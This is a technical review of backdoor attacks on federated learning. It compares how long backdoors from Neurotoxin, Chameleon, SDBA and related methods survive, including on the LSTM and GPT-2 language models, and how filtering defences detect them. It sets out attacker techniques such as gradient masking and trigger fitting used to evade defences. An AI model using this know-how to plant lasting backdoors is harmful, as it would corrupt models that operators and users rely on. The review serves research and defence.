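*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) proposes another hybrid, F3BA, which flips the signs of some weights that matter little to the main task and adjusts the trigger to change the model's internal features as much as possible. Combining these techniques does not guarantee that a backdoor lasts. In the Robust Learning Rate test with five malicious clients, F3BA's backdoor accuracy fell below 50% within 150 rounds. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that F3BA fits its trigger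 to the malicious client's own model, which can differ considerably from the shared model after averaging.

### Neurotoxin against its rivals

The table shows the main durability tests that include Neurotoxin, taken from papers that propose rival methods. All the tests use image data and a ResNet18 model. Lifespans are in rounds after the attack, except where a paper describes the result only in general terms.

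| Rival | Data | Attackers and attack window | Defence | Threshold | Neurotoxin | Rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | CIFAR-100 | 1 in every round for 150 rounds | Norm clipping | 50% | 112 | 661 |
| Forecasting attack | CIFAR-100 | 1 in every round for 150 rounds | Norm clipping | 50% | 112 | 229 |
| A3FL | CIFAR-10 | 5 of 100 clients, 100 rounds | Robust Learning Rate | 50% | Under 150 | Over 1,000 |
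| SPA | Not specified | 3 of 100 clients, 100 rounds | None | 90% for SPA | Rapid decline | Over 900 |
| EDBA | CIFAR-10 | Number not specified, first 400 rounds | FLAME | Not specified | Gradual decline | Stable for over 1,000 |
| DOPA | CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 clients, 50 rounds | FoolsGold or RFA | Not specified | Rapid decline with more attackers | Near 100% throughout a 2,000-round run |

FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, and RFA replaces the average with a kind of median.

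Only the first two rows share a setup, so only their lifespans can be compared directly. The remaining rows compare Neurotoxin with one rival at a time. The A3FL and SPA tests differ in the number of attackers, the defence and the threshold, but Zhu and colleagues ran both attacks in the SPA test and found that they lasted about equally long.

The number of poisoned updates also varies widely. The Chameleon attacker submitted 150. Since the server picks a tenth of the clients in each round, the attacker would submit about 50 in the A3FL test, 30 in the SPA test and five in the DOPA test. Neurotoxin used at least 40 in all its own experiments. The tests with few poisoned updates therefore measure how quickly an attack plants a backdoor as well as how long the backdoor lasts, and fitted triggers make a backdoor much easier to plant.

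Chameleon lost its lead over Neurotoxin in another test by Zhu and colleagues, where the attacker had fewer chances because the server selected a single malicious client only about ten times. At the end of the attack, Chameleon's backdoor accuracy was 49% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, compared with 64% and 75% for Neurotoxin. A3FL and SPA exceeded 97% on both datasets. Chameleon seems to need a longer attack before its durability becomes useful.

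Another problem with the EDBA row is that the version of Neurotoxin Wang, Wang and colleagues describe does not match the method's recommended setting. They state that it updates only the top 5% of parameters. If those are the parameters with the largest honest updates, they confined the backdoor to the ones Neurotoxin is designed to avoid. If they are the 5% that change least, 95% of parameters were masked, far more than the 1% to 5% that worked best in the original experiments. The description may just be imprecise.

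SDBA is not in the table because it was compared only with Neurotoxin and the baseline attack, so its rank among all persistent attacks is unknown. Its rank can't be inferred from the other papers either, because SDBA's results are for text and all these comparisons are for images. A fitted image trigger also has no simple equivalent in text, because an attacker can't adjust words by small amounts as it can pixels. EDBA's text version instead chooses which positions in a sentence to replace and fills them with rare words. Its backdoor persisted on Yelp reviews after the attacker left, but the rare words could have protected it anyway, since few honest clients train on them.

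### Does masking itself help in these tests?

The rival attacks differ from Neurotoxin in several ways at once, so their lead does not show whether masking helps. Comparing Neurotoxin with the baseline attack on the same backdoor is a better test. Dai and Li provide several such pairs, and the table gives their lifespans in rounds, all with norm clipping.

| Backdoor | Condition | Threshold | Baseline | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
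|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles on a black background | Norm clipping only | 50% | 133 | 112 | 661 |
| Bicycles on a black background | Krum added | 50% | 57 | 53 | 72 |
| Bicycles on a black background | FLAME added | 50% | 17 | 30 | 102 |
| Cars in front of striped walls | ResNet18 | 40% | 215 | 221 | 1,120 |
| Cars in front of striped walls | ResNet34 | 40% | 13 | 7 | 567 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | Norm clipping only | 50% | 40 | 60 | 184 |
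| Pixel patch that affects only some classes | Norm clipping only | 50% | 627 | 949 | 1,566 |

Masking lengthened the backdoor's lifespan by about half for the noise and pixel-patch triggers. For the natural triggers without an added defence, it made almost no difference or shortened the lifespan. One reason may be that the attacks were long, lasting 150 rounds for the bicycles and 230 for the cars. In the original Neurotoxin experiments, masking's relative advantage also shrank as the number of poisoned rounds grew. But the triggers differ too, so attack length may not be the reason, and a gap of a few rounds could be chance.

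The deeper ResNet34 model shortened all three lifespans for the striped-wall backdoor, and the baseline and Neurotoxin backdoors disappeared almost at once. This is evidence against a general rule that larger models hold backdoors longer, which the Neurotoxin paper inferred from GPT-2.

Masking's benefit is much less consistent in these experiments than in the original ones. Chameleon lasted longest in every row, and its lead over Neurotoxin ranged from 36% with Krum to about 80-fold on ResNet34. Dai and Li designed Chameleon and chose the tests, so its margin is less reliable than the comparison between Neurotoxin and the baseline, neither of which they designed.

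### Can an attacker combine masking with the other methods?

In principle, masking works with any choice of poisoned data, and Neurotoxin successfully combined it with edge-case images. The noise and pixel-patch results show that it can also help with different artificial triggers. Masking should also be compatible with DBA and FCBA, because each malicious client could apply a mask while training on its piece of the trigger, but Neurotoxin did not test divided triggers.

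A fitted trigger is also easy to combine with masking, since the attacker can finish the trigger before training the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues added EDBA's trigger to Neurotoxin, attacking only in the first 200 rounds. The combination had higher backdoor accuracy and lasted longer than Neurotoxin alone. They would also have needed to run the EDBA trigger without a mask, under the same conditions, to find out whether the mask helped the backdoor last.

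Masking might interfere with Chameleon and SPA. Both try to place the features of triggered images among those of the target class, which honest clients keep training. The weights that produce those features may be the ones that honest updates change most, which the attacker must leave alone under Neurotoxin. A small mask might leave enough other weights for these methods to work, but both papers only compare their method with Neurotoxin and don't test the two together.

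Forecasting would combine more naturally with masking. The attacker could use the last update to exclude the coordinates that change most, then train the rest to withstand the updates it expects. Dai and Li ran the two attacks only separately, so their results do not show whether a forecast would improve a masked backdoor or only protect it from changes that masking already avoids.

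## How far can the published lifespans be trusted?

Published lifespans differ partly because researchers test the attacks differently. They start and stop the count at different points, choose different thresholds, and give the attacker anywhere from five poisoned updates to about 2,000.

### When the count starts and stops

Zhang and colleagues give two versions of lifespan in one definition. In words, it is the first round after the attacker leaves in which backdoor accuracy drops below the threshold. Their formula is

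$$\max\{t : A_t > \kappa\}$$

where $A_t$ is backdoor accuracy in round $t$, counted from the first round without the attacker, and $\kappa$ is the threshold. This picks out the last round above the threshold. If accuracy falls steadily, the two versions differ by a single round. If it dips and recovers, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw on their image model, they can differ a great deal.

The formula in *SDBA* also takes the last round above the threshold, but subtracts the round in which the attack began, so the lifespan includes the attack itself. The paper's text, however, describes the lifespan in rounds after the attack ended.

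Suppose an attack runs from round 1 to round 100. Backdoor accuracy stays above 50% until round 120, sits at 45% from round 121 to 125, recovers to more than 50% from round 126 to 140, and then falls for good. With a threshold of 50%, this invented backdoor has several lifespans:

| Rule | Lifespan |
|---|---|
| First drop after the attacker leaves (Neurotoxin's text) | 21 |
| Last round above the threshold, counted from the attacker's departure (Neurotoxin's formula) | 40 |
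| Last round above the threshold, counted from the start of the attack (SDBA's formula) | 139 |
| All rounds above the threshold after the attacker leaves | 35 |

SDBA's LSTM lifespans must follow the rule in the paper's text rather than its formula. The baseline backdoor had a lifespan of 36 rounds and the attack ran for 100, so under the formula the backdoor would have died while the attacker was still renewing it. The GPT-2 lifespans could have come from either rule, because that attack ran for only 30 rounds and every lifespan in the paper's comparisons of attacks on that model was at least 128 rounds.

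The round from which a lifespan is counted also changes how large an attack's advantage looks. Without a defence, the LSTM backdoors lasted 36 rounds with the baseline and 118 with Neurotoxin, a ratio of 3.3. Adding the 100 rounds of the attack to both would reduce the ratio to 1.6.

Dao and colleagues define lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which accuracy "remains above" 50%. This doesn't specify whether counting stops when accuracy first falls below 50%, but one of their results suggests that it continues. Under the Robust Learning Rate defence, an edge-case backdoor averaged 2.8% accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, yet its lifespan was 133 rounds. If counting stopped at the first drop, accuracy would have had to jump above 50% just as the attacker left and stay there for 133 rounds. More likely, accuracy fluctuated widely and the count included later recoveries.

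### What the threshold does

*SDBA* gives lifespans at several thresholds, which shows how much the choice matters. These are the LSTM results when the server used weak differential privacy:

| Threshold | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 30% | 63 | 113 |
| 3% | 133 | 218 |

In the same two runs, the attacks tie at a threshold of 50%, but SDBA's backdoor lasts 64% longer than Neurotoxin's at 3%. SDBA's backdoor stopped working on most triggered inputs just as early as Neurotoxin's, but then faded more slowly. That slower fading gives an attacker 85 more rounds if occasional success is enough, but doesn't help if the backdoor has to work most of the time. On GPT-2 with the same defence, SDBA led by only 144 rounds to 128 at a threshold of 80%, but by 380 to 188 at 50%.

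A single threshold is especially misleading when accuracy hovers around it. With norm clipping, a pixel-patch backdoor that Dao and colleagues planted on CIFAR-10 averaged 48.9% accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and an edge-case backdoor averaged 46.8%. Despite this small difference, the patch has a lifespan of 127 rounds and the edge-case backdoor zero.

A published lifespan also cannot exceed the time researchers spend monitoring the backdoor. Dao and colleagues trained for 300 rounds after the attack, and many of the lifespans they report are exactly 299. Those backdoors lasted at least that long, but the results can't be used to rank them against each other.

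### The same attack in another laboratory

In *SDBA*, Choe and colleagues nearly repeated one of the original Neurotoxin experiments. Both groups used a Reddit LSTM with 8,000 clients, the nationality triggers, 100 poisoned rounds and norm clipping. Zhang and colleagues measured a lifespan of 235 rounds at the 50% threshold, while Choe and colleagues measured 61. Even at a 3% threshold, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted only 166 rounds in *SDBA*, so it had almost disappeared well before the backdoor in the original experiment fell to 50%.

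Differences in the clipping bound, the masked share or the state of the model when the attack began could each have caused the gap. The relative benefit of masking was more consistent. Masking multiplied the baseline's lifespan by 4.3 in the original experiment and by 3.3 in the rerun without a defence, though at the 3% threshold. These results are much stronger evidence that masking prolongs the backdoor on this task than they are for any particular number of rounds.

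### A common benchmark

In BackFed (July 2025, revised that November), Dao and colleagues tried to test attacks and defences under the same conditions. They considered earlier results hard to compare because studies differed in how unevenly they divided the data, how often the attacker took part, and whether the server weighted clients by dataset size.

In their main image experiments, the attacker controls 10% of the clients and the server selects clients at random. The attack begins once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. Each malicious client has its own data and poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. On CIFAR-10, the server picks ten of 100 clients per round, so the attacker submits about one poisoned update per round on average. In about a third of the rounds, no malicious client takes part.

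The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. It gives the average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, in per cent, followed by the lifespan in rounds. A3FL and IBA are the attacks that fit a trigger to the model. For each coordinate separately, the median takes the middle value among the clients, and the trimmed mean discards the extremes and averages the rest.

| Server rule | Pixel patch | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
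|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 / 263 | 46.6 / 0 | 96.9 / 299 | 100 / 299 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 / 127 | 46.8 / 0 | 90.0 / 299 | 100 / 299 |
| Median | 59.5 / 6 | 50.7 / 26 | 98.9 / 92 | 100 / 299 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 / 20 | 57.3 / 15 | 100 / 292 | 100 / 299 |
| RFA | 81.0 / 70 | 54.0 / 39 | 99.4 / 297 | 100 / 299 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 / 30 | 14.5 / 2 | 100 / 126 | 100 / 299 |
| Krum | 5.1 / 0 | 32.5 / 0 | 31.9 / 3 | 100 / 299 |
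| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3 / 97 | 2.8 / 133 | 64.5 / 28 | 60.8 / 68 |

A ranking of attacks on one dataset may not hold on another. An ordinary pixel patch with no masking lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg, while the same kind of patch lasted 48 rounds on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 and 198 rounds on FEMNIST.

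IBA's lifespan of 299 rounds warrants the same caution as DOPA's results, because Dao and colleagues found that IBA's trigger already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything.

DBA's divided trigger never reached the threshold under FedAvg on either dataset. Its inventors had assumed that all malicious clients take part together at fixed intervals. When Dao and colleagues recreated similar conditions, the backdoor became stronger and lasted longer.

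Lifespans also depend on the server learning rate, the fraction of the clients' average update that the server applies to the model. In a separate test of the pixel patch, the backdoor took hold and faded faster at a high rate than at a rate of 0.1. The one-coordinate formula from Sun, Li and colleagues explains the slower fading. At a tenth of the rate, honest clients remove a tenth as much of the attacker's shift per round, so the shift lasts about ten times as long. Lifespans counted in rounds therefore represent different amounts of honest training if the servers used different rates.

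This might explain an odd pattern in the table. With the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold, the pixel patch was more accurate during the attack than under FedAvg, but its lifespan fell from 263 rounds to between 20 and 70. A higher server learning rate would produce that pattern. Dao and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for every defence that has this setting, but they don't discuss whether differences in the rate caused the pattern.

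### What the benchmark found about defences

Krum was the most reliable of these server rules against repeated poisoning, although it did nothing against IBA. It also failed on CIFAR-10 when all the malicious clients attacked in one round with enlarged updates, which raised backdoor accuracy to 75.8%. Krum selects updates that resemble one another, and the enlarged updates were close together. Norm clipping reduced the same attack's backdoor accuracy to 0%, but it barely weakened backdoors planted over many rounds.

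Robust Learning Rate was the only rule that weakened IBA on CIFAR-10, but few operators would accept the loss of accuracy it can cause. In a test on FEMNIST with no attacker, it cut main accuracy by more than half, from 74.8% under FedAvg to 27.9%. Main accuracy was 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median.

Dao and colleagues also tested defences that try to identify and discard malicious updates. The best on CIFAR-10 was a version of Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one. It caught 83% of the malicious updates in the pixel-patch attack, but it needed the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. FLAME caught 11.5%, and only 4.1% of the updates it discarded were malicious. Discarding updates at random would have given a higher share, because about 15% of the updates in the scored rounds were malicious. DeepSight caught 10.4% of malicious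 updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST.

None of these defence tests used a masked attack.

### How Neurotoxin and Chameleon fared

Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with a pixel patch on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg. They plotted backdoor accuracy but gave no lifespans. Results for both methods depended on whether the malicious clients trained on the same data. They argue that separate data makes the backdoor easier to forget because clients with different data push the model in different directions. They add that each Neurotoxin client has a different mask, so together the clients change many more parameters, including some that honest clients use.

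The part of the explanation about masks does not fit Neurotoxin's published algorithm, which derives the mask from the last aggregated update. Every client in a round can calculate that update from the same global models, so malicious clients in the same round would have identical masks. The explanation would work if BackFed calculates each mask from the client's own data, but BackFed would then be testing a variant of Neurotoxin.

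The finding could still matter, because earlier experiments, including those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Dai and Li, used one dataset for all the malicious clients. Giving each client separate data makes the test harder for an attack but not clearly more realistic, since one attacker who controls several devices can copy the same poisoned data to all of them. Dao and colleagues themselves let malicious clients share triggers and updates.

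Dao and colleagues' text experiments show how strongly the set-up can affect lifespan. They attacked a Reddit next-word LSTM using model replacement and the sentence about pasta from a certain neighbourhood. Without any masking, backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% during the 200 rounds after the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' leading example, the accuracy of the unmasked backdoor on the same kind of model fell below 50% after 11 rounds. But Dao and colleagues' attacker used a much less common phrase and submitted about 2,000 enlarged updates, compared with 40 clipped ones in Zhang and colleagues' example.

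### Errors in the experiments

According to Dao and colleagues, the Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing. The Neurotoxin paper's notation is consistent with this, since Zhang and colleagues use one symbol for both the attacker's training data and the data that determines lifespan. A test on the training images shows whether the model still mislabels those images, but not whether it would mislabel new ones. The problem is probably less serious for the text backdoors, whose triggers are meant to be the same phrases in training and in use.

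The masked and unmasked attacks shared this flaw, so it does not by itself explain why the masked backdoors lasted longer. But it makes the absolute lifespans less trustworthy, especially for the base-case image backdoor with its 512 relabelled images.

Dao and colleagues also object that this backdoor affects images from only one class, whereas most studies use a trigger that gives images from every class the same label. They report that it causes class 5 to be labeled as class 2, but the Neurotoxin paper gives the target as class 9. This discrepancy makes exact reproduction harder.

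They found coding errors in other attacks too. Most attacks add the trigger after rescaling the image, although a real attacker can only alter the image beforehand. A3FL's code allowed poisoned images to take values between −2 and 2, when the valid range is 0 to 1, so its trigger could be stronger than any real image permits. Correcting this made the attack significantly less effective. But in the benchmark's own CIFAR-10 test, A3FL still reached almost 97% under FedAvg and lasted until the experiment ended, so the error doesn't fully explain its durability. The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculated distances in its version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight look less effective than it was.

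Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed may have errors of its own, which could affect methods including Neurotoxin and FLAME. They also concede that a fixed population with 10% malicious clients may not resemble real systems.

### Too few rounds to take hold

The weakest published results for Neurotoxin come from Qin and colleagues, who compared it with their own attack, DOPA. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, they let the attacker act for 50 rounds and averaged backdoor accuracy over the next ten. With one malicious client among 100, Neurotoxin averaged 0.76% under FedAvg. With ten malicious clients it averaged 63.5%, but only 3.35% when the server clipped updates to a length of 1.

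They suspected that the window was too short, so they repeated the test with 100 rounds and ten malicious clients. Backdoor accuracy rose considerably under several defences, and the results with clipping and differential privacy agreed with the original paper. However, this test differed from the single-attacker test in both the number of attackers and the length of the window. The earlier test with ten attackers is a cleaner comparison because only the window differs, and it suggests that the extra rounds were important under clipping.

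Qin and colleagues explain that the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' original experiments took part in 40 consecutive rounds, while their own attacker took part fewer than ten times. Zhang and colleagues did use 40 rounds in some of their Reddit experiments, but the gap was much larger for images. Their CIFAR-10 attacks ran for 200 or 250 rounds, while Qin and colleagues' single attacker would have submitted about five updates.

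A short attack window hinders a masked attack more than an unmasked one because masking excludes the coordinates where the poisoned gradient may be largest. In the earlier ten-coordinate example, a clipped masked update made 57% as much progress as an unmasked one. Suppose each unmasked update contributes 0.1 and the backdoor starts to work when the total reaches 1. If honest training removed nothing between updates, the unmasked attack would need ten updates and the masked attack 18. An experiment that allowed only 12 would record a lifespan of zero for the masked backdoor, no matter how slowly it would have faded once planted. Long gaps between updates make the backdoor harder to plant because honest training can undo some of the progress.

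The rerun therefore supports the claim that Neurotoxin can plant a backdoor given enough rounds, but shows that it is a poor choice for an attacker who has few. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the time until it fell below 50%, so the rerun does not independently confirm the original lifespans.

### One run per setting

Even with the same rules and set-up, a lifespan would vary from run to run because it depends on which honest clients the server picks. Zhang et al., Choe et al. and Dao et al. do not state how many times they ran each setting or how much the results varied. Qin et al. used a single fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. This lets others repeat the run but does not show whether another seed would give a similar result.

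Chance seems to affect the published lifespans. The Neurotoxin paper reports lifespans of both 279 and 405 rounds for the masked base-case backdoor on CIFAR-10. The nationality backdoor's lifespan fell, rose and fell again as the masked share increased from 1% to 15%, which is hard to explain as a smooth effect of masking.

In *SDBA*'s table of LSTM lifespans under defences, 21 of the 33 non-zero values appear more than once, across different attacks, defences and thresholds. So many matches would be surprising if the runs were independent. Perhaps every run used the same sequence of clients, so that certain rounds weakened all the backdoors at once. This would make the comparison between attacks fairer, but the lifespans would then depend on that particular sequence.

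Differences as large as 11 rounds against 67 are unlikely to come from chance alone, particularly since masking also helped with the other Reddit triggers. Smaller gaps, such as 133 rounds for the baseline against 112 for Neurotoxin in Dai and Li's bicycle test, could easily reverse with another seed.

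## Which defences stop or remove a masked backdoor?

Clipping updates and adding small amounts of noise will, at best, shorten the time a masked backdoor lasts. In two 2026 tests on image models, filters that inspect every client's update held Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy to about 2% or less. But these filters need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. There is much less evidence that a masked backdoor can be removed once it is in the model.

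### Clipping and noise

The server clipped updates in all the original Neurotoxin experiments, so the lifespans measured there already reflect clipping. Clipping does not single out masked updates, because their norms can be as large as those of any other update. In *SDBA*'s tests on GPT-2, clipping made little difference. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 423 rounds with clipping and 391 without, and SDBA's lasted 561 with and 565 without.

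Weak differential privacy adds random noise to every coordinate, including those that honest clients leave alone. In the Reddit test by Zhang and colleagues, the noise cut the masked backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41. The masked backdoor lost a larger share of its lifespan than the unmasked one did, but it still lasted three times as long.

Noise also worked better than clipping alone on GPT-2, where it shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 423 rounds to 188 and SDBA's from 561 to 380. Noise acts slowly because its random steps partly cancel. A coordinate's typical drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so doubling the drift takes four times as many rounds. Stronger noise would act faster, but these experiments used amounts small enough to preserve accuracy on the main task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a server could add enough noise to prevent the attacker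 from planting the backdoor, with or without a mask.

### Applying only the largest changes

Neurotoxin avoids the coordinates that change most, so a server could respond by changing only those. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, proposed a defence of this kind before Neurotoxin existed. Each client's update is first clipped to a fixed length. The server then averages the updates, keeps the $k$ largest entries of the average and discards the rest:

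$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \text{top}_k\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S_t} \text{clip}(\Delta_i)\right)$$

Suppose nine clients submit the honest update from the earlier ten-coordinate example and the tenth is a masked attacker. The honest clients move coordinates 1 and 4 of the average by 0.81 and 0.54, and no other coordinate by more than 0.045. A server that keeps only the two largest entries would normally apply coordinates 1 and 4. The masked update is zero in both, so none of the backdoor reaches the model. Without clipping, the attacker could submit an update large enough to push other coordinates into the top two.

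Ashwinee Panda and Prateek Mittal, who helped invent SparseFed, also worked on Neurotoxin and tested the attack against their own defence. Zhang and colleagues describe SparseFed as almost designed to counter Neurotoxin. On the Reddit task, SparseFed weakened the attack but did not stop it, and the masked backdoor still lasted longer than the unmasked one.

They do not explain how the backdoor got through, but it could have done so because the two rules can select different coordinates. The attacker masks the largest coordinates of the previous round, while the server keeps the largest of the current one. The server may also keep more coordinates than the attacker masks. In the example, a server that kept four entries would apply two that the attacker can change.

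SparseFed could even make the part of a backdoor that gets through last longer than it would under FedAvg. If that part sits in coordinates where honest changes are small, the server discards those changes too, so honest training erodes the backdoor more slowly. Measuring how far those coordinates move after the attacker leaves would show whether this happens.

### Comparing clients with one another

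A filter tries to find the malicious updates and leave them out of the average. With Multi-Krum, the server scores each update by its distance from the updates nearest to it:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server averages the updates with the lowest scores and discards the rest. FLAME compares directions instead of distances. It keeps the largest group of updates that point in similar directions, then clips them and adds noise.

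A masked update stands out more when the honest clients agree. If they all make large changes to the same coordinates, an update with zeros there is conspicuous. In the ten-coordinate example, coordinates 1 and 4 alone would put the masked update at least 1.08 away from every honest one. But clients with different data often produce updates that point in different directions. Two updates of length 1 in unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart, and a malicious update of the same length in a third unrelated direction is just as far from both.

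*SDBA* compares masked attacks under these filters most directly. The table gives lifespans in rounds on the Reddit LSTM, at the 50% threshold, after 100 poisoned rounds.

| Server defence | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 61 | 107 |
| Weak differential privacy | 25 | 25 |
| Multi-Krum | 49 | 61 |
| FLAME | 55 | 62 |
| Norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 13 |
| Weak differential privacy and Multi-Krum | 46 | 78 |

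Neither Multi-Krum nor FLAME stopped SDBA or Neurotoxin when used alone. Lifespans without a defence are reported only at the 3% threshold. At that threshold, the filters did little against SDBA, whose backdoor lasted 166 rounds with no defence, 166 with Multi-Krum and 162 with FLAME. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 118 rounds with no defence, 103 with Multi-Krum and 78 with FLAME.

Clipping combined with Multi-Krum was far more effective, possibly because SDBA's malicious client rescales its update to the permitted length when the server clips. This may make the update longer than most honest ones, which would make it easier for Multi-Krum to discard.

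In the last row of the table, adding Multi-Krum to weak differential privacy made both backdoors last longer. This is harder to explain, because a filter should not help an attacker. Noise might distort the distances that Multi-Krum relies on, but that would make the filter useless rather than harmful. Chance could account for some of the difference. It could also have affected the success of clipping with Multi-Krum, which comes from the same set of runs.

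Choe and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum or FLAME on GPT-2 because comparing such large updates in pairs took too much computation. But ten clients make only 45 pairs, so the problem may have been their single graphics card more than the filters.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of filter, which uses a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct updates. The filter treats an update as suspicious if the network reconstructs it badly. This did not stop Neurotoxin from planting a backdoor in a model that recognises handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker trains on plausible real images, so its updates resemble ordinary ones.

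A server could also look for the mask directly. A Neurotoxin update is exactly zero in the coordinates that changed most in the last round, and few honest clients would send such an update by accident. Choe and colleagues argue that a search for sparse updates would also catch honest clients, whose changes can be very small once the model has converged. That objection is weaker against a search for exact zeros in the coordinates that changed most. Attackers can try to disguise the zeros, though, so the test would probably catch only careless attackers.

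### Filters from 2025 and 2026

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that backdoors concentrate in a few layers. A backdoor that barely shows in an update with millions of entries may be obvious in the layers that carry it. For each layer, the server measures how much the clients' updates differ in direction, averaged over all pairs of clients. It then groups the clients using only the five layers where they differ most, and provisionally trusts the largest group.

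Honest clients with unusual data can also disagree with the majority, so a second step scores each client over several rounds and returns some suspects to the trusted group. The description of this step is inconsistent. Honest clients supposedly score high, but the rules readmit low-scoring suspects and remove trusted clients with unusually high scores. For the remaining suspects, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result less than a third of the normal weight.

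In the tests, 20 clients, four of them malicious, took part in every round for 100 rounds. The table shows the results against Neurotoxin as percentages, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100. FedGrad is an older filter that compares the clients' final layers.

| Server rule | Backdoor accuracy | Main accuracy | Honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99.5 / 96.4 | 89.7 / 70.0 | None |
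| FedGrad | 99.9 / 100.0 | 82.3 / 44.6 | 98.0 / 100 |
| FLAME | 1.3 / 0.1 | 83.5 / 57.0 | 31.9 / 31.9 |
| FoolsGold | 1.5 / 0.2 | 86.1 / 67.3 | 32.5 / 1.0 |
| FedSurrogate | 2.1 / 0.3 | 86.9 / 66.8 | 8.3 / 7.9 |

FLAME also stopped the backdoor, but it greatly reduced main accuracy. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) also tested FLAME in *MARS*, with 20 updates per round, four of them malicious. In most of their tests, it rejected exactly 31.25% of the honest updates, or 5 of 16. This is the result we would expect if FLAME kept the smallest possible majority, 11 of the 20 updates, and all 11 were honest. It would then discard nine updates in every round, which makes it easier to catch the four malicious ones.

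FoolsGold matched or beat FedSurrogate on every measure for CIFAR-100. FoolsGold penalises similar updates, which suits a test in which four malicious clients attack together. The usual Neurotoxin experiment has only one malicious client per round, so there is no other malicious client for it to resemble. FedGrad caught only 1% of the malicious clients and rejected nearly all the honest ones, so it apparently labelled the two groups the wrong way round.

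Abacha and colleagues also tested FedSurrogate against the attack by Zhuang and colleagues that poisons only backdoor-critical layers. Backdoor accuracy was 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100, although FedSurrogate rejected 16% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. Backdoor accuracy also stayed below 2.6% for two attacks that they designed with full knowledge of the defence. However, the defence depends on a clear honest majority. Against an ordinary backdoor, it worked with up to 35% of clients malicious, but backdoor accuracy reached 15% when 40% of clients were malicious and 75% when 45% were.

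These tests may overstate how well the filters work. Malicious clients made five passes over their data in each round and honest clients made two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. The same 20 clients also took part in every round, so the server could build up a record of each. FLAME's performance depended heavily on the set-up. It caught every malicious client in this Neurotoxin test but only 11.5% of malicious updates in BackFed, where the attack was an ordinary pixel patch.

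FedMAST, from September 2026, combines many weak signals. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, take 22 measurements of each update, including its length, its direction and how its changes are spread over the layers. For each measurement $x$, the server calculates how far a client is from the median of the round:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

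MAD is the median distance from the median, a measure of spread that a few extreme clients cannot distort much. The first test flags large values of $z$. The second combines pairs of measurements $a$ and $b$ as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, because an attacker who hides one irregularity may create another. Two values of 2.5 combine to about 3.5. The third compares the update with those the server accepted in earlier rounds. The server normally rejects a client that fails two of the three tests. A separate check monitors each client for slow, steady changes in its updates.

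In the Neurotoxin test, the server chose ten of 100 clients per round, and one of the ten was malicious. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and backdoor accuracy averaged 1.1% over the last 100 rounds. When the server used a trimmed mean instead, backdoor accuracy averaged 94.4%. Each of the three tests flagged at least 99.5% of the malicious updates by itself, so Neurotoxin was apparently easy to recognise. The trimmed mean is a weak baseline, though, because it does not try to identify malicious clients.

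The attack on backdoor-critical layers reached a backdoor accuracy of 1.0% under FedMAST and almost 100% under Multi-Krum, which accepted 57% of the malicious updates. Subramanian and colleagues then designed a version of the attack to evade FedMAST. Its backdoor accuracy was 26% under FLAME but stayed below 1% under FedMAST.

FedMAST rejected 10% of honest updates in the Neurotoxin test and 15% in the critical-layer test. Across the six main attacks, five clients' data sets accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69% of those clients' updates. In a real system, the model might learn little from them.

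The main FedMAST runs also began with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which an operator may not have. Another test had no such record and used an attacker that enlarged its updates. The server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and backdoor accuracy reached about 20%. From the third round on, the server rejected every malicious update.

Both defences look strong against masked attacks on images, but their inventors ran the tests, and neither paper tests one on a language model. SDBA's best results were on GPT-2, whose updates have hundreds of times as many entries as those of the small network in the FedMAST experiments.

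The evidence for two defences from 2025 is less direct. MARS estimates each neuron's "backdoor energy" from its weights alone, as the largest factor by which the neuron can magnify a change in its input. For example, a simple neuron with weights 3 and 4 has a backdoor energy of 5. The server collects the top 5% of values in each layer, uses them to divide the clients into two groups, and normally discards the group with the higher values. The main experiments cover model replacement and two attacks built to evade detection, CerP and 3DFed, but no gradient-masking attack. MARS kept backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10% for all three attacks, which is roughly chance for ten classes.

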